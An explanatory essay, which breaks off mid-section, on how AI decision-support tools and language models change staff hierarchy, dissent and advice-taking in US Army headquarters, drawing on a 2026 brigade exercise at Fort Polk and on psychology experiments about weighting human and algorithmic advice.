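# How AI Recommendations Change Hierarchy, Dissent and Authority in Military Headquarters

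## How a military headquarters reaches a decision, and where AI enters

A commander controls a force through a military headquarters, whose staff collect information, make plans and write the orders that subordinate units carry out. American headquarters have been adding artificial intelligence to this work since 2020. The early software sorted intelligence and helped pick targets. More recently, staffs have added language models, which are AI systems trained on text that answer questions and draft documents. Some officers now use them to read incoming orders and write outgoing ones.

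A headquarters is a workplace where people with ranks and careers disagree, and software that drafts the analysis may change whose view prevails. Much of the writing on these tools deals instead with their speed and error rates. The US Army is a good case to start with because it publishes its planning method step by step, and three of its captains have described planning a brigade's battles with AI.

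### Who decides and who advises

The staff consists of the officers and soldiers who gather information, prepare plans and advise a commander, who alone decides. *Staff Positions* (2014), an older Army text, describes every staff as having a chief of staff or executive officer above a coordinating group, a special group and a personal group. The coordinating group does most of the planning, and its sections are numbered. ARSOF History's *The General Staff System* lists 1 for personnel, 2 for intelligence, 3 for operations and training, 4 for logistics and 6 for signals. A letter before the number marks the level of command, so the intelligence officer of a brigade (a few thousand soldiers) is the S2, and the one at a division, the next level up, is the G2. The special group consists of technical specialists. Members of the personal group report directly to the commander. *Staff Structure*,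 an Army text from 2005, says that the chaplain, for example, has direct access to the commander and that no other officer coordinates the chaplain's work.

The chief of staff runs this process for the commander; in a brigade, the executive officer does. In a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on the post, one combatant commander (an officer who heads all US forces in a region or for a particular function) called the chief "a coach, directing the staff". Another wrote that the chief must accept "being an inch deep and a mile wide". The chief also has considerable influence over what the commander sees and when.

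Under the Army doctrine announced in *Combined Arms Center launches new mission command doctrine*, only "a properly designated commander" has command and control, the right to direct forces towards a mission. A section head has no such formal authority over the commander or other sections.

Section heads have influence over one another rather than formal authority. An intelligence officer cannot order the operations officer to drop a plan, but can make the plan very hard to defend by reporting enemy armour on its main route. Influence comes from holding information that others lack, from reputation, from access to the commander, and from having written the draft that everyone else is marking up. Staffs distributed it unevenly even before they had language models. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects observations from Army units, describes staff officers who divert sergeants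 to administrative tasks during the critical phases of planning and leave the sergeants' tactical experience out of the plan. A language model that drafts an order gives nobody new authority to sign it, so if it changes the hierarchy, it does so through influence.

### The seven steps

The Army calls its planning method the military decision-making process. Its seven steps date back to at least 1997, when the Army printed them on the cover of its manual *Staff Organization and Operations*. In 2022 the Army gave the method its own field manual, *Planning and Orders Production*, which it has since reissued.

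1. Receipt of mission. An order arrives from the higher headquarters. The staff works out how much time it has and sends its own subordinate units a warning order, a short notice of what is coming, so that they can start to prepare.
2. Mission analysis. The staff picks the order apart for tasks (some stated, some only implied), limits, assumptions and risks, and studies the ground and the enemy. The commander states an intent: the purpose of the operation and what success would look like.
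3. Course of action development. The staff devises several candidate plans. Each is a course of action.
4. Course of action analysis. The staff war-games each plan, playing it through move by move while someone, usually from the intelligence section, plays the enemy.
5. Course of action comparison. The staff scores the plans against a set of criteria.
6. Course of action approval. The staff briefs the commander and recommends a plan. The commander picks one, alters one or sends the staff back to start again.
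7. Orders production. The staff writes the chosen plan up as an operation order and issues it.

As a rule of thumb, a headquarters should use no more than a third of the available time and leave the rest to the units below, which need to do their own planning.

In practice, staffs often do less than the written method requires. The 2015 Army handbook *Military Decisionmaking Process* reports that units often omit steps when time is short, and that trainers had seen the ability to plan in detail decline over the previous decade. Kuczynski (2023), in *Military Decision-Making Process*, was still trying to reverse what he called negative trends, and noted that staffs do better at the Army's training centres when they have practised the process beforehand. So a tool that saves hours is being introduced to staffs who badly want the time and already skip some of the checking.

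### Where staffs argue

Much of the argument starts in the running estimates. A running estimate is a staff section's continuously updated assessment of its own field, such as intelligence or supply. It involves a good deal of judgement, even though it looks like a report of facts. A logistics officer who says the brigade has fuel for two days has assumed how far the vehicles will drive, and an operations officer who wants a longer advance will challenge that assumption. Army analysts complain in *Running Estimates* that commanders frequently leave meetings without what they need to decide, because staffs present raw data without analysis. The analysts want staffs to present conclusions and recommendations. A language model can write these in seconds, even if nobody in the section has done the analysis.

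Staffs also disagree when they compare courses of action, often about the arithmetic. They choose their criteria early. The Army article *MDMP & Risk* treats the criteria as the list of main risks in another format, and recommends that the same people draw up both during mission analysis. One advantage of this timing is that no plan exists yet, so nobody can pick criteria to suit a favourite. The weights matter as much as the criteria. Suppose a staff compares two plans on speed, protection of the force and ease of supply. On each, it gives the better plan a 1 and the worse plan a 2, so the lower total wins. Plan A is faster, and Plan B is better on the other two. With equal weights, A totals 5 and B totals 4, so B wins. If speed counts three times, A totals 7 and B totals 8, so A wins, although nothing about the enemy, the ground or either plan has changed.

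Evaluation criteria are easy to weight incorrectly. In April 2016 the Army issued a change to its staff manual, *Commander and Staff Organization and Operations* (2014), partly to correct errors in how to weight them. A language model that ranks two plans also uses weights, which either come from the user or are left unstated in the answer.

Staffs sometimes compare courses of action only for show. The Army article *Risk-Decision Methodology* describes staffs "habituated to producing a directed COA (with two throwaways)", where COA means course of action. The commander has already said which plan he wants. The staff develops it properly, adds two weak alternatives because the process calls for them, and then finds that the commander's plan scores best. Organisational researchers would call this a legitimating use of analysis, meaning that the analysis is used to justify a choice already made.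 Staffs can do this without any software, so AI is not necessarily to blame when it happens.

The last open argument takes place at the decision briefing. By then the staff has either agreed on a recommendation or, as Army doctrine has traditionally provided, left the choice of recommendation to the chief of staff. An officer who still thinks the plan is wrong has to say so in front of the commander, against a proposal that the chief of staff has endorsed and colleagues have spent a night preparing.

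Staffs also have a written route for disagreement. An officer who drafts a proposal sends it to the sections it affects, and each one marks it "concur" or "nonconcur". A nonconcurrence is a staff officer's formal, recorded refusal to endorse a proposal. The drafter normally changes the proposal or answers the objection in writing, and the commander sees both the objection and the response. The commander can still go ahead, but the written record makes it hard for anyone between the objector and the commander to suppress the disagreement. This process suits staff papers that have days to circulate. In a 24-hour planning cycle, officers are more likely to object aloud over a map, which leaves no record unless somebody writes the objection down.

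The finished order should also follow mission command, which means stating the purpose and leaving subordinates free to choose how to achieve it. The Army's 2019 manual, which the Center for Army Lessons Learned was still citing in October 2025, defines mission command as a way of commanding that "empowers subordinate decision making" and lets units carry out the plan in their own way, as far as the situation allows. War Room, the online journal of the Army War College, compares this with the 2012 wording, in which the commander enabled "disciplined initiative within the commander's intent", and notes that the definition no longer includes the word "commander". Both versions leave subordinates room to decide, and a headquarters that can see and write faster could give them either more room or less.

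### Three orders at Fort Polk

In April 2026 the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models during a rotation at the Joint Readiness Training Center at Fort Polk, Louisiana, where Army brigades fight a simulated war against an opposing force stationed there. Captains Chris Lajeunesse, Joseph Palazini and James Tulskie, who served on the brigade staff, wrote about it for the Modern War Institute at West Point.

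Their main example comes twelve hours into a planning cycle. The lead plans officer put on a headset and talked through a defensive operation in sequence for twenty minutes, while the intelligence and fire support officers added details from their own fields and a transcription tool recorded every word. The staff then ran the transcript through an AI tool trained on the structure of Army orders, and thirty minutes later had a first draft of a brigade operation order in the correct format. Over the rotation, they produced three complete orders in roughly 23 hours each. The captains say this is significantly faster than most brigades manage under the same pressure, though they give no figures for other brigades.

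The brigade also used AI at other steps. When the division's order arrived, a tool extracted the stated and implied tasks, the constraints and the deadlines. The captains say the brigade's warning order came within one hour of receiving the division's order. Breaking Defense's *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning* (2026) reports that their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, told reporters it took less than half an hour. The two figures may measure different things, but either would be quick. During mission analysis, another tool turned documents into a structured draft, so the operations officer could bring that to the briefing instead of marked-up notes. After the plan was settled, AI kept the timelines and matrices consistent with each other whenever someone changed a detail.

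The executive officer used AI differently, having a tool generate awkward questions for the meeting where the sections synchronise their work, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaches thirty minutes early. Bell told reporters that the staff also used AI to look for weaknesses in courses of action, according to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026). The captains present this as the machine coaching the staff, and it may well have improved the plan. It also meant that the executive officer's juniors had to answer challenges he had not had to think up.

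Humans still did the middle part of the process. The plans officer built courses of action by hand at the map with the commander and the operations officer, instead of asking AI for them. The brigade did not use AI to set the commander's intent, choose the decisive operation, authorise fires, accept risk or sign orders. People also checked what the tools wrote and found many errors. The Modern War Institute account, which can list only the errors someone caught, includes wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, time and distance calculations that were off by thirty to sixty minutes, and plausible names for control measures (the lines and areas on a map that keep units coordinated) that did not exist in the original order. The captains write that section chiefs caught these errors because they refused to treat AI output as validated.

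Bell and his captains give different reasons for keeping AI away from course of action development. The captains say the commander owns the conceptual work, and AI belongs with the supporting labour done by the staff. Bell says language models are no good at the task because they "don't really understand three-dimensional space", as he told Breaking Defense. If the captains are right, the boundary should hold however good the models get, but if Bell's reason is the real one, it will last only until a model handles terrain well enough to impress a commander. Other parts of the Army are already working on that. The Army reported in *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) that its data scientists had tried out COA-GPT, an experimental platform for AI-supported courses of action, at Fort Irwin in California. They hope it will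 cut planning from days or hours to seconds.

The boundary was also less clear than either version suggests. Over ten days of operations, the brigade's intelligence section took in more than 25,000 reports from drones and other sources, all processed by AI. That is about a hundred an hour, day and night, far more than the section could read with care. The plans officer drew his concepts by hand, but he based them on a picture of the enemy that AI had presumably helped to make. Finding the implied tasks in an order is also more than clerical work, because if the tool misses one and no one notices, every course of action leaves it out.

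A subtler problem with the transcript method is that three or more officers spoke in those twenty minutes, presumably with different degrees of confidence, but the draft came out in a single doctrinal voice. When a person writes up the notes, the others can ask that person where a sentence came from. With a generated draft, they can find out only if someone has kept the provenance, the record of which person, source, model and prompt a finding came from. The captains address part of this problem by calling for version control and a named validator for each class of product before a brigade adopts any of these tools. They say a brigade that adopts AI without such rules is worse off than one that doesn't adopt it.

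This one brigade's experience is close to direct evidence, because a real staff used the tools under real time pressure. But the people who described it had helped run the experiment (Lajeunesse was the brigade's innovation officer), and the tools worked on an unclassified, connected network that no enemy was attacking. Bell and the captains were writing about time and quality, and their account is useful on both. On hierarchy, it mostly shows what to investigate, because they did not report who spoke up, who deferred to a draft, or whether anyone lost an argument because of one.

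Military classrooms provide a little more evidence. *Accelerating Decision-Making* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) describes how the Army's Command and General Staff College tried language models in staff war-gaming. The Marine Command and Staff College ran five planning exercises in its 2024–2025 academic year, and according to War on the Rocks, participants used AI unevenly. Sometimes it supported creative thinking, and sometimes teams set it aside because of group dynamics or a member's expertise. These were students, however, whose next postings did not depend on a commander's approval.

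### What headquarters use in late 2026

The most widespread system is Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, which is software that analyses information or recommends options to a human who makes the decision. The software company Palantir is its main integrator. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) traces Maven's spread from a first, not very successful test at the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps in August 2020 to 20,000 active users in 2025 and licences at every combatant command by early 2026. These licences make the software available to the most senior US field headquarters, though they don't establish that it is used there daily.

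They say systems of this type take in data of all kinds, generate insights fitted to each user's role, let users build their own displays, automate some of the steps that follow a decision, share a common body of knowledge, and connect to existing systems. Generating insights for each role comes closest to a staff officer's job. In their examples, the software would show a logistics planner which units are likely to run short of ammunition and give options for resupply. For a combatant commander, it would highlight unusual enemy behaviour, assess the risks and suggest ways to deter it. A staff section would call that a running estimate with a recommendation, and the commander could now have one before hearing from the section.

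Staffs get language models through GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's central portal for AI tools. It offers Google's Gemini and recently added products from OpenAI and xAI, according to Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer (ExecutiveGov, 2026). Stanley also said that Maven is expanding beyond intelligence into logistics, force readiness and budgeting data. The numbered sections write their estimates in these fields. A brigade can go further on its own. Sections of the brigade at Fort Polk fed doctrine into language models and built their own bots, one each for personnel, logistics and intelligence. If two of those sections disagreed, each might well present a machine's analysis.

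An essay in Military Strategy Magazine calls the true effect of these models on human thinking and decision-making "unexplored", and for working headquarters that is about right. But enough is known about how headquarters reach decisions to ask specific questions. Do staff sections use AI to win arguments, so that the section with the better tool, or the one quicker at using it, beats the section with the better case? Do juniors stay silent because they must now contradict a polished draft as well as a superior? And when the commander already has a favourite, does a machine's agreement give that choice the authority of an independent finding, in a way that two throwaway plans never could?

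## How much weight decision-makers give to people and to machines

All of those questions depend on how much people change their judgments when they receive advice, and on whether it matters if the advice came from a person or a machine. Psychologists have measured this since at least the 1990s, mostly with students and online volunteers. None of the experiments described here took place in a headquarters, and only one recruited people whose jobs resemble a staff officer's. But unlike the accounts from Fort Polk, they put numbers on the effect of advice.

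### The judge-advisor experiment

The usual method is the judge-advisor experiment. A participant, the "judge", estimates something that has a correct answer, such as the height of Niagara Falls. The experimenter then shows the judge someone else's estimate, and the judge gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance between the first estimate and the advice that the judge moves:

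weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose a commander expects an operation to take 40 hours, and his logistics officer estimates 60. If the commander then settles on 45, he has moved 5 of the 20 hours between the two estimates, so he gave the advice a weight of 0.25. If he settles on 52, he has moved 12 hours, and the weight is 0.6. A weight of 0 means he ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means he adopted it fully.

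*Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) reports that people typically move 30 to 35 per cent of the way toward an advisor's estimate. That is usually too little. If the judge and the advisor are about equally well informed, and neither knows who is closer, the best policy is to average their estimates, which gives the advice a weight of 0.5. If the operation really takes 50 hours, the commander and the logistics officer are each ten hours out, and their average is exactly right. Averages are rarely exact, but errors in opposite directions cancel out, and a judge who barely moves loses most of that benefit.

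The right weight depends on how much the advisor knows compared with the decision-maker, though. A logistics officer who has counted the fuel deserves a weight above 0.5 on a question about fuel, while a lieutenant guessing at something the commander has done five times deserves less. Low weight is a mistake only if the advisor knew enough to deserve more. Experimenters can control how much an advisor knows, but a headquarters usually can't check it.

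The formula also can't be used when the advice matches the first estimate. If the commander expects 40 hours and hears 40, the denominator is zero and the weight is undefined. Agreement can still make him more confident, so researchers have to measure confidence separately. This limitation matters when the advice comes from a language model, because language models tend to agree with their users.

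### Power makes people listen less

*The detrimental effects of power on confidence, advice taking, and accuracy* (See et al., 2011) found in four studies that people who feel powerful give advice less weight.

The first study surveyed 208 people about to start a business degree, most of whom still had full-time jobs. They rated their own confidence and their power at work, such as their say over pay, hiring and decisions that affected others. On average, about four colleagues then rated how readily each person reconsidered decisions after hearing from coworkers. People with more power got lower ratings, but the effect was small (a standardised coefficient of −0.12) and statistically significant only after the researchers controlled for gender, time spent working together and how good a leader the colleagues thought the person was. Colleagues also tended to rate people who took advice as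 better leaders, so bosses who fear that taking advice makes them look weak may be wrong.

In the second study, 63 undergraduates estimated the tuition fees of seven American universities, then saw answers attributed to another student, which were actually the correct fees rounded to the nearest hundred dollars. On average, the undergraduates moved their estimates 45 per cent of the way towards these answers. Those who described themselves as powerful in their relationships moved less.

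Neither study could show that power was the cause, so the third was an experiment. The researchers asked 254 adults to guess the value of the coins in three jars. Some then spent two minutes writing about a time when they had power, some about a time when they lacked it, and a control group about their recent meals. All then saw the correct answers, presented as another person's guesses. The weight of advice was 0.19 in the high-power group, 0.28 in the low-power group and 0.26 in the control group. The high-power group was also more confident in its first guesses, although these were no more accurate than the other groups' guesses. Since the low-power and control groups gave the advice similar weight, power seems to have made people listen less, rather than powerlessness making them listen more.

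The fourth study tested whether giving advice less weight makes powerful people's answers less accurate. It repeated the tuition task with 126 undergraduates, using real students' answers as the advice, some good and some bad. The high-power group gave the advice a weight of 0.19, and the low-power group gave it 0.25. The high-power group's final answers were wrong by $10,015 on average, against $8,748 for the low-power group. See and colleagues call this difference significant in their general discussion, but their test gave p = 0.086, above the usual threshold of 0.05. In a more convincing comparison, they worked out how well each participant would have done by always averaging their own estimate with the advisor's. The low-power group did $498 worse than that, and the high-power group did $1,542 worse (p = 0.013).

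These effects are fairly small. With the third study's weights, a commander who first estimates 40 hours and is then advised 60 would end up just under 44 hours if he felt powerful and at about 45.5 if he felt powerless. Both groups moved much less than they should have, a common mistake that feeling powerful made somewhat worse.

The confidence results may matter more to a headquarters. In all four studies, confidence explained at least part of the link between power and ignoring advice. In the fourth, participants became more confident after seeing the advice, including the high-power group, who had hardly used it. A commander might similarly leave a briefing more confident in a plan that the briefing was supposed to test.

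### Expertise, rank and a paper with a data problem

Decision-makers normally give more weight to advisors who have more experience or knowledge, and to advisors who express more confidence. *Power, Competitiveness, and Advice Taking* (Tost, Gino and Larrick, 2012) cites many earlier studies for both points. The second is relevant to language models because they can write a weak estimate in the same confident prose as a strong one.

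Their own experiments suggest that people who feel powerful stop distinguishing good advisors from poor ones. In the first, 107 students guessed people's weights from photographs, wrote an essay like the ones in See and colleagues' experiments, and then guessed again with advice. The high-power group ignored the advice completely on 65.6 per cent of judgements, compared with 34.2 per cent in the control group and 25.7 per cent in the low-power group.

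The second experiment, which used jars of coins and 132 students, varied the advisor's experience. Some students were told that their advisor had done ten practice rounds with feedback. The low-power group ignored this experienced advisor on 9.4 per cent of judgements and an inexperienced one on 23.3 per cent. The high-power group ignored the experienced advisor on 75.5 per cent and the inexperienced one on 67.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance.

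A third experiment, with 199 students, compared advisors from the top 5 per cent of an earlier session with average performers and found much the same pattern. The high-power group also felt more competitive when the advisor was an expert, which Tost and colleagues interpret as participants defending their own standing. In a fourth experiment, the researchers encouraged powerful participants to feel cooperative towards their advisors, and those participants then gave experts' advice more weight than novices' advice.

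If this is right, it is bad news for specialists on a staff, because being the best-informed section head would not bring any extra influence over the decision-maker.

Harvard has since found that Gino committed research misconduct, which she disputes. Those findings alone don't settle whether this paper, which has two other authors, is reliable. Many Co-Authors, a project set up to trace the data behind all her articles, invited her 143 co-authors to report whether Gino had been involved in collecting the data for each study and whether they had ever had access to the raw files. The project publishes their answers without vetting them, so even a reassuring answer would be a co-author's unverified account.

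The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Two of the experiments had similar designs, both using three jars of coins and a short essay about power. See and colleagues found weights of 0.19 and 0.28, a gap of 0.09, while Tost and colleagues found 0.14 and 0.63, a gap of 0.49. Differences in participants and payment may explain some of this, and nothing in the comparison shows that anyone altered data, but the smaller estimate is a safer guide. See and colleagues separately found that power reduces advice-taking, so that general finding doesn't rely on the Tost paper. The claim that powerful people treat experts and novices alike depends on the Tost paper and is best treated as unconfirmed.

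These experiments are much less informative about rank than about expertise. They varied how powerful the judge felt, but the advisor was always a stranger who ranked neither above nor below the judge. See and colleagues list status differences between judge and advisor as a question for future research. A colonel might discount a captain's advice because the captain is junior, or trust it more because the captain did the work.

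### Human and algorithmic advice

Logg and colleagues changed only the stated source of the advice in the standard experiment. Everyone in a given task received the same advice, but some participants read that it came from other people and others that it came from an algorithm. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of many people's estimates, and averaging is a simple algorithm.

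Participants gave advice more weight when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm than when it was labelled as coming from a person. When 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, the weight of advice was 0.45 with the algorithm label and 0.30 with the human one. It was 0.37 against 0.21 for predictions of where songs would rank in the charts, and 0.38 against 0.26 even for predictions of whether one stranger would find another attractive. Logg and colleagues call this algorithm appreciation. They also asked 119 researchers to predict the attraction result, and on average the researchers expected people to prefer the human advice.

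The preference for the algorithm weakened when the alternative was participants' own judgement. In another experiment, 403 people chose which estimate would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 per cent chose the algorithm's, but only 66 per cent chose it over their own. When Logg and colleagues told people that an algorithm had drawn on 314 people's estimates, participants should have adopted its answer almost entirely, but they moved only about a third of the way towards it.

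Researchers have also long studied algorithm aversion, the reluctance to use an algorithm even when it is more accurate than a person. The psychologist Paul Meehl wrote in 1954 that experts doubted a simple statistical formula could outperform them. The best-known modern experiments are by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015). As Logg and colleagues describe them, people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less likely to choose it, even though it still beat human forecasters on average. People who hadn't seen it perform either preferred it or were indifferent. People can therefore show both appreciation and aversion, because their trust in an algorithm can start high and fall after they see it make an error.

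Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, tested both error and difficulty in three experiments with a total of 1,500 participants. Participants counted the people in photographs of crowds, with advice labelled as coming from either "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, the algorithm label raised the weight of advice by about 0.11 on easy photographs and by a further 0.04 on hard ones. The extra reliance on hard photographs was about the same in all three experiments. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier studies found no effect of difficulty, or the opposite effect.

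In the third experiment, half of the advice was double the true number. Participants gave this bad advice less weight whatever its label, but the drop was slightly larger for the algorithm (more than 14 percentage points, against 11 for the crowd). In the first experiment, after receiving some algorithmic advice, participants spent less time on later photographs and were more confident in their own first guesses, which is a concern for a busy staff.

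Trust in a language model may therefore vary with rank, though nobody has measured this in a headquarters. The section chiefs who checked the drafts at Fort Polk had seen the tools fail, but a commander who reads only the corrected order doesn't see those failures. If the experiments are a guide, the officers who correct the drafts will trust the software less than the commander does, and he may take their warnings as ordinary resistance to new equipment.

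### When the judges were national security professionals

The participants in the fourth experiment in *Algorithm appreciation* most closely resemble a military staff. Logg and colleagues recruited 70 people through email lists on national security, most of them government employees or contractors. The researchers treat them as experienced forecasters, though they did not forecast full-time. On a scale of how often they made forecasts at work, from 1 (barely ever) to 7 (several times a day), they averaged 3.7, compared with 2.3 for 301 online participants.

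Both groups guessed the man's weight from the photograph and then estimated the probability of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or European government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack by the end of that year, and that Britain would formally begin leaving the EU before July 2017. Everyone received the same advice on the events, which came from a forecasting tournament and was labeled as coming from either a human or an algorithm.

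The online participants again gave more weight to the algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to either source, less than the 0.3 usually found in such research. The two groups were about equally accurate when the advice was labelled as coming from people, but the online participants were more accurate when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm, because they had moved further towards the advice.

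The professionals heavily discounted advice from people as well as from algorithms, although this result is often presented as evidence that experts hate algorithms. If senior officers behave like them, commanders will mostly ignore both machine recommendations and junior officers' advice, so the machine won't overwhelm their judgement.

The finding that professionals lost accuracy is less secure than the finding about weight. It rests on only three events, and the advice was badly wrong on one of them, giving the cyber sanctions a 12 per cent chance shortly before they happened. Logg and colleagues scored forecasts from 0 for perfect to 2 for completely wrong. The advice scored 0.08, 1.55 and 0.42, an average of 0.68, which is worse than the 0.50 that someone would have scored by answering 50 per cent every time. The advice therefore helped only in comparison with participants' own first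 guesses, which were presumably worse. On three other events, the professionals who discounted the advice might have been more accurate than those who followed it.

The two groups differed in gender as well as expertise. Of the 70 professionals, 67 were men, while the online group was about half women, and in two of See and colleagues' four studies women took more advice than men. The makeup of the groups could therefore explain some of the professionals' apparent stubbornness. But Logg and colleagues cite one similar result from another profession, where experienced attorneys gave less weight to advice about verdicts than law students did.

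### Several AI advisors at once

A commander may get advice from more than one AI system, since each section can consult its own. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) tested how people respond to advice from panels of one, three or five AI advisors. Each of the 348 participants, recruited through a Japanese crowdsourcing site, judged 50 cases of one type: whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again.

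Each advisor was a decision tree, a simple program that sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no tests. The tree produced the answer, and the language model GPT-4o turned the tree's reasoning into a short explanation. Every tree was right on exactly 70 per cent of the cases, while participants were right on about 64 per cent before they saw any advice.

Three advisors improved participants' accuracy compared with one on the income and dating tasks, but not on reoffending. Five gave no significant improvement over one on any task. What changed behaviour more was whether the advisors agreed. When participants had first disagreed with the majority of a five-advisor panel, they switched to its answer in these proportions of cases:

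| Panel of five | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Four against one | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Three against two | 30% | 21% | 28% |

When one advisor dissented from an otherwise unanimous panel, switching fell sharply on reoffending and dating. The drop on income was too small to be statistically reliable.

Agreement among advisors also drew people away from correct answers. With three advisors on the income task, participants who started with the right answer kept it 21 per cent of the time when all three advisors were wrong, and 60 per cent of the time when one was right. The difference was similar in the other two tasks. Unanimous advice raised participants' confidence, while divided advice tended to lower it.

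Participants reported little pressure from the AI, rating its pushiness between 1.1 and 1.6 on average on a scale from 0 to 6, whatever the size of the panel. Officers who followed the software most of the time during an exercise may therefore honestly tell trainers afterwards that it didn't pressure them. Giving the advisors names, faces and a conversational tone made no significant difference to accuracy or switching.

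The experiment is weaker because Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomize when the panel would agree. The panel agreed whenever the trees happened to give the same answer, and unanimous panels were right more often than divided ones. Following a unanimous panel was therefore often sensible, and some of the extra switching may be due to the cases themselves. Still, participants who gave up correct answers when a unanimous panel was wrong were treating agreement as stronger evidence than it was.

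Agreement among AI tools could be even weaker evidence in a headquarters. The trees shared some blind spots because they were all trained on the same 500 cases. If three section bots like those at Fort Polk run on the same model and draw on the same manuals, their agreement resembles one officer giving the same opinion three times, but the commander would see three sections concur.

### When a junior officer and a machine disagree

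None of these experiments had a senior person receive advice from both a subordinate and a machine, so what follows is inference. It also assumes that the junior officer speaks up, which is a separate problem.

A commander who discounts two advisors equally will end up closer to the one whose estimate was already nearer his own. For example, a commander might expect 40 hours, while a captain estimates 60 and the planning software estimates 44. If he moves a fifth of the way towards each, he adds 4 hours for the captain and a little under 1 for the software. He ends up at about 45, close to the software's figure, even though he gave it no more weight than the captain's.

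A commander who listens properly can have a similar problem. If he averages his own estimate of 40 with the captain's 60, he gets 50. If the software's estimate is also 40 and he averages all three, he gets about 47. This is reasonable if the software had independent information about the operation. But if someone on the staff typed the commander's assumptions into the prompt, the commander has counted his own opinion twice and the captain's once.

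The disagreement itself may also make the commander more likely to keep his original plan. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants mostly kept their own answers when the panel split three to two, and many of those answers were wrong. A commander whose captain and software contradict each other has a defensible reason to trust neither and follow his first instinct, so the captain can have the better argument and still fail to change the plan.

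Whether the captain would do better without the machine depends on how the commander weighs advice. If he is like Logg and colleagues' online participants, he will give the software's estimate more weight than the same estimate from a person, which could seriously weaken the captain's influence. If he is like the national security professionals, he will give little weight to either, and the captain's main problem will be the commander's own first estimate. In both cases, the captain has good reason to bring a machine's analysis that supports the 60.

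### From coin jars to plans

The results probably apply best to narrow questions with a numerical answer, such as how long a move will take, how much ammunition a unit needs or how many vehicles are in an image. Counting vehicles is quite close to the task Bogert and colleagues set. An intelligence section that handles thousands of reports a day also faces the sort of difficulty that made their participants rely on the algorithm.

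Choosing between courses of action is further removed from the numerical estimates used in advice experiments. A commander can borrow parts of one plan for another, but he can't move 25 per cent of the way from a river crossing to an air assault. The study by See and colleagues did not test yes-or-no decisions. Tsuchiya and Baba's participants did make them, but every case had a known correct answer. A commander never learns how the rejected plan would have gone, so he gets little of the feedback that might teach him whose advice to trust.

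Military power is also different from the kind in these experiments. Twenty years of promotion might have a larger effect than a few minutes spent writing about having been in charge. It might also have a smaller one, because officers train for years in how to use a staff, and a commander who ignores the logistics officer can run out of fuel. The survey of working people is the best check on this, and it found only a slight effect, but its respondents were 28 years old on average and had about seven direct reports. The participants in the experiments also knew almost nothing about the strangers who advised them, whereas a commander knows whether his intelligence officer tends to exaggerate.

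The timing of advice could matter most. In a judge-advisor experiment, the judge always gives an estimate before receiving any advice. In the Army's planning method, the commander usually hears the staff's mission analysis before deciding much, and a language model may have drafted parts of it. See and colleagues suggest that people who receive advice first have had no chance to grow confident in their own view, so the powerful and the powerless might both stay close to the advice. A commander who heavily discounts advice once he has made up his mind could still be quite easy to steer before then, whether a person or a model produced the first number he saw.

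## Using AI analysis to win staff arguments

If the first number a commander hears can steer him, a staff officer has good reason to supply it. Officers used fuel tables and war-game results to support their arguments long before they had language models, and they picked the results that helped them. A model lets them produce more of this material, faster and in the format the commander expects. The accounts from Fort Polk don't cover this, so the evidence comes from research on how organisations use analysis, a long fight in the Pentagon over who did the calculations, and a think tank that used a model in a bureaucratic dispute.

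### Deciding, persuading and justifying

When a staff uses analysis to make a decision, the result can still change the plan. For example, if the supply section finds that the brigade lacks the fuel for a longer advance, the advance gets shorter. An officer uses analysis to persuade when he already knows which plan he wants and is looking for evidence to convince others. A staff uses analysis to legitimate a plan after the commander has chosen it, as with the throwaway plans.

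The finished slide may look the same whether an officer used the AI analysis to make up his mind or to persuade others. If he would have thrown out the opposite result and tried again, he wasn't using the analysis to decide. Persuasion isn't dishonest in itself, and an intelligence officer who believes the main road is mined ought to argue hard. But the commander is misled if he mistakes an advocate's case for an independent finding.

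Organisations also collect far more information than they need for their decisions. Feldman and March (1981), in *Information in organizations as signal and symbol*, describe organisations that gather information and don't use it, ask for more while ignoring what they have, and collect some of it after making the decision it was meant to inform. They argue that this happens partly because gathering information signals that the decision-maker is competent and chose for good reasons. As the management blog Eight to Late (2012) summarises it, the more information someone assembles, the more competent he looks, even if he ignores it. Feldman and March add that people who supply information often have a stake in the decision, so a sensible decision-maker discounts what they supply.

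A forty-page annex used to show that a staff section had at least worked hard on it. A model can write one in minutes, so a document's length is now weak evidence of effort. Commanders may take some time to stop judging effort by length.

The historian Theodore Porter argued in *Trust in Numbers* (1995) that officials turn to numbers when outsiders contest their authority, because a calculation made under fixed rules looks impersonal and is harder to dismiss as one person's opinion. An elite with secure standing can rely on its own judgement. One of his main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and flood defences and developed strict rules for cost-benefit analysis while rival agencies and hostile businesses were attacking its projects. If the same holds in a headquarters, the keenest users of AI analysis will be people with little influence, such as a supply officer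 whom the operations section usually overrules, and a commander with a strong reputation will need it least.

### From the prompt to the briefing

Suppose a brigade's operations officer wants to advance by the northern road, which is faster, and the supply officer wants the southern road, which is easier to keep open. Each asks a language model for help.

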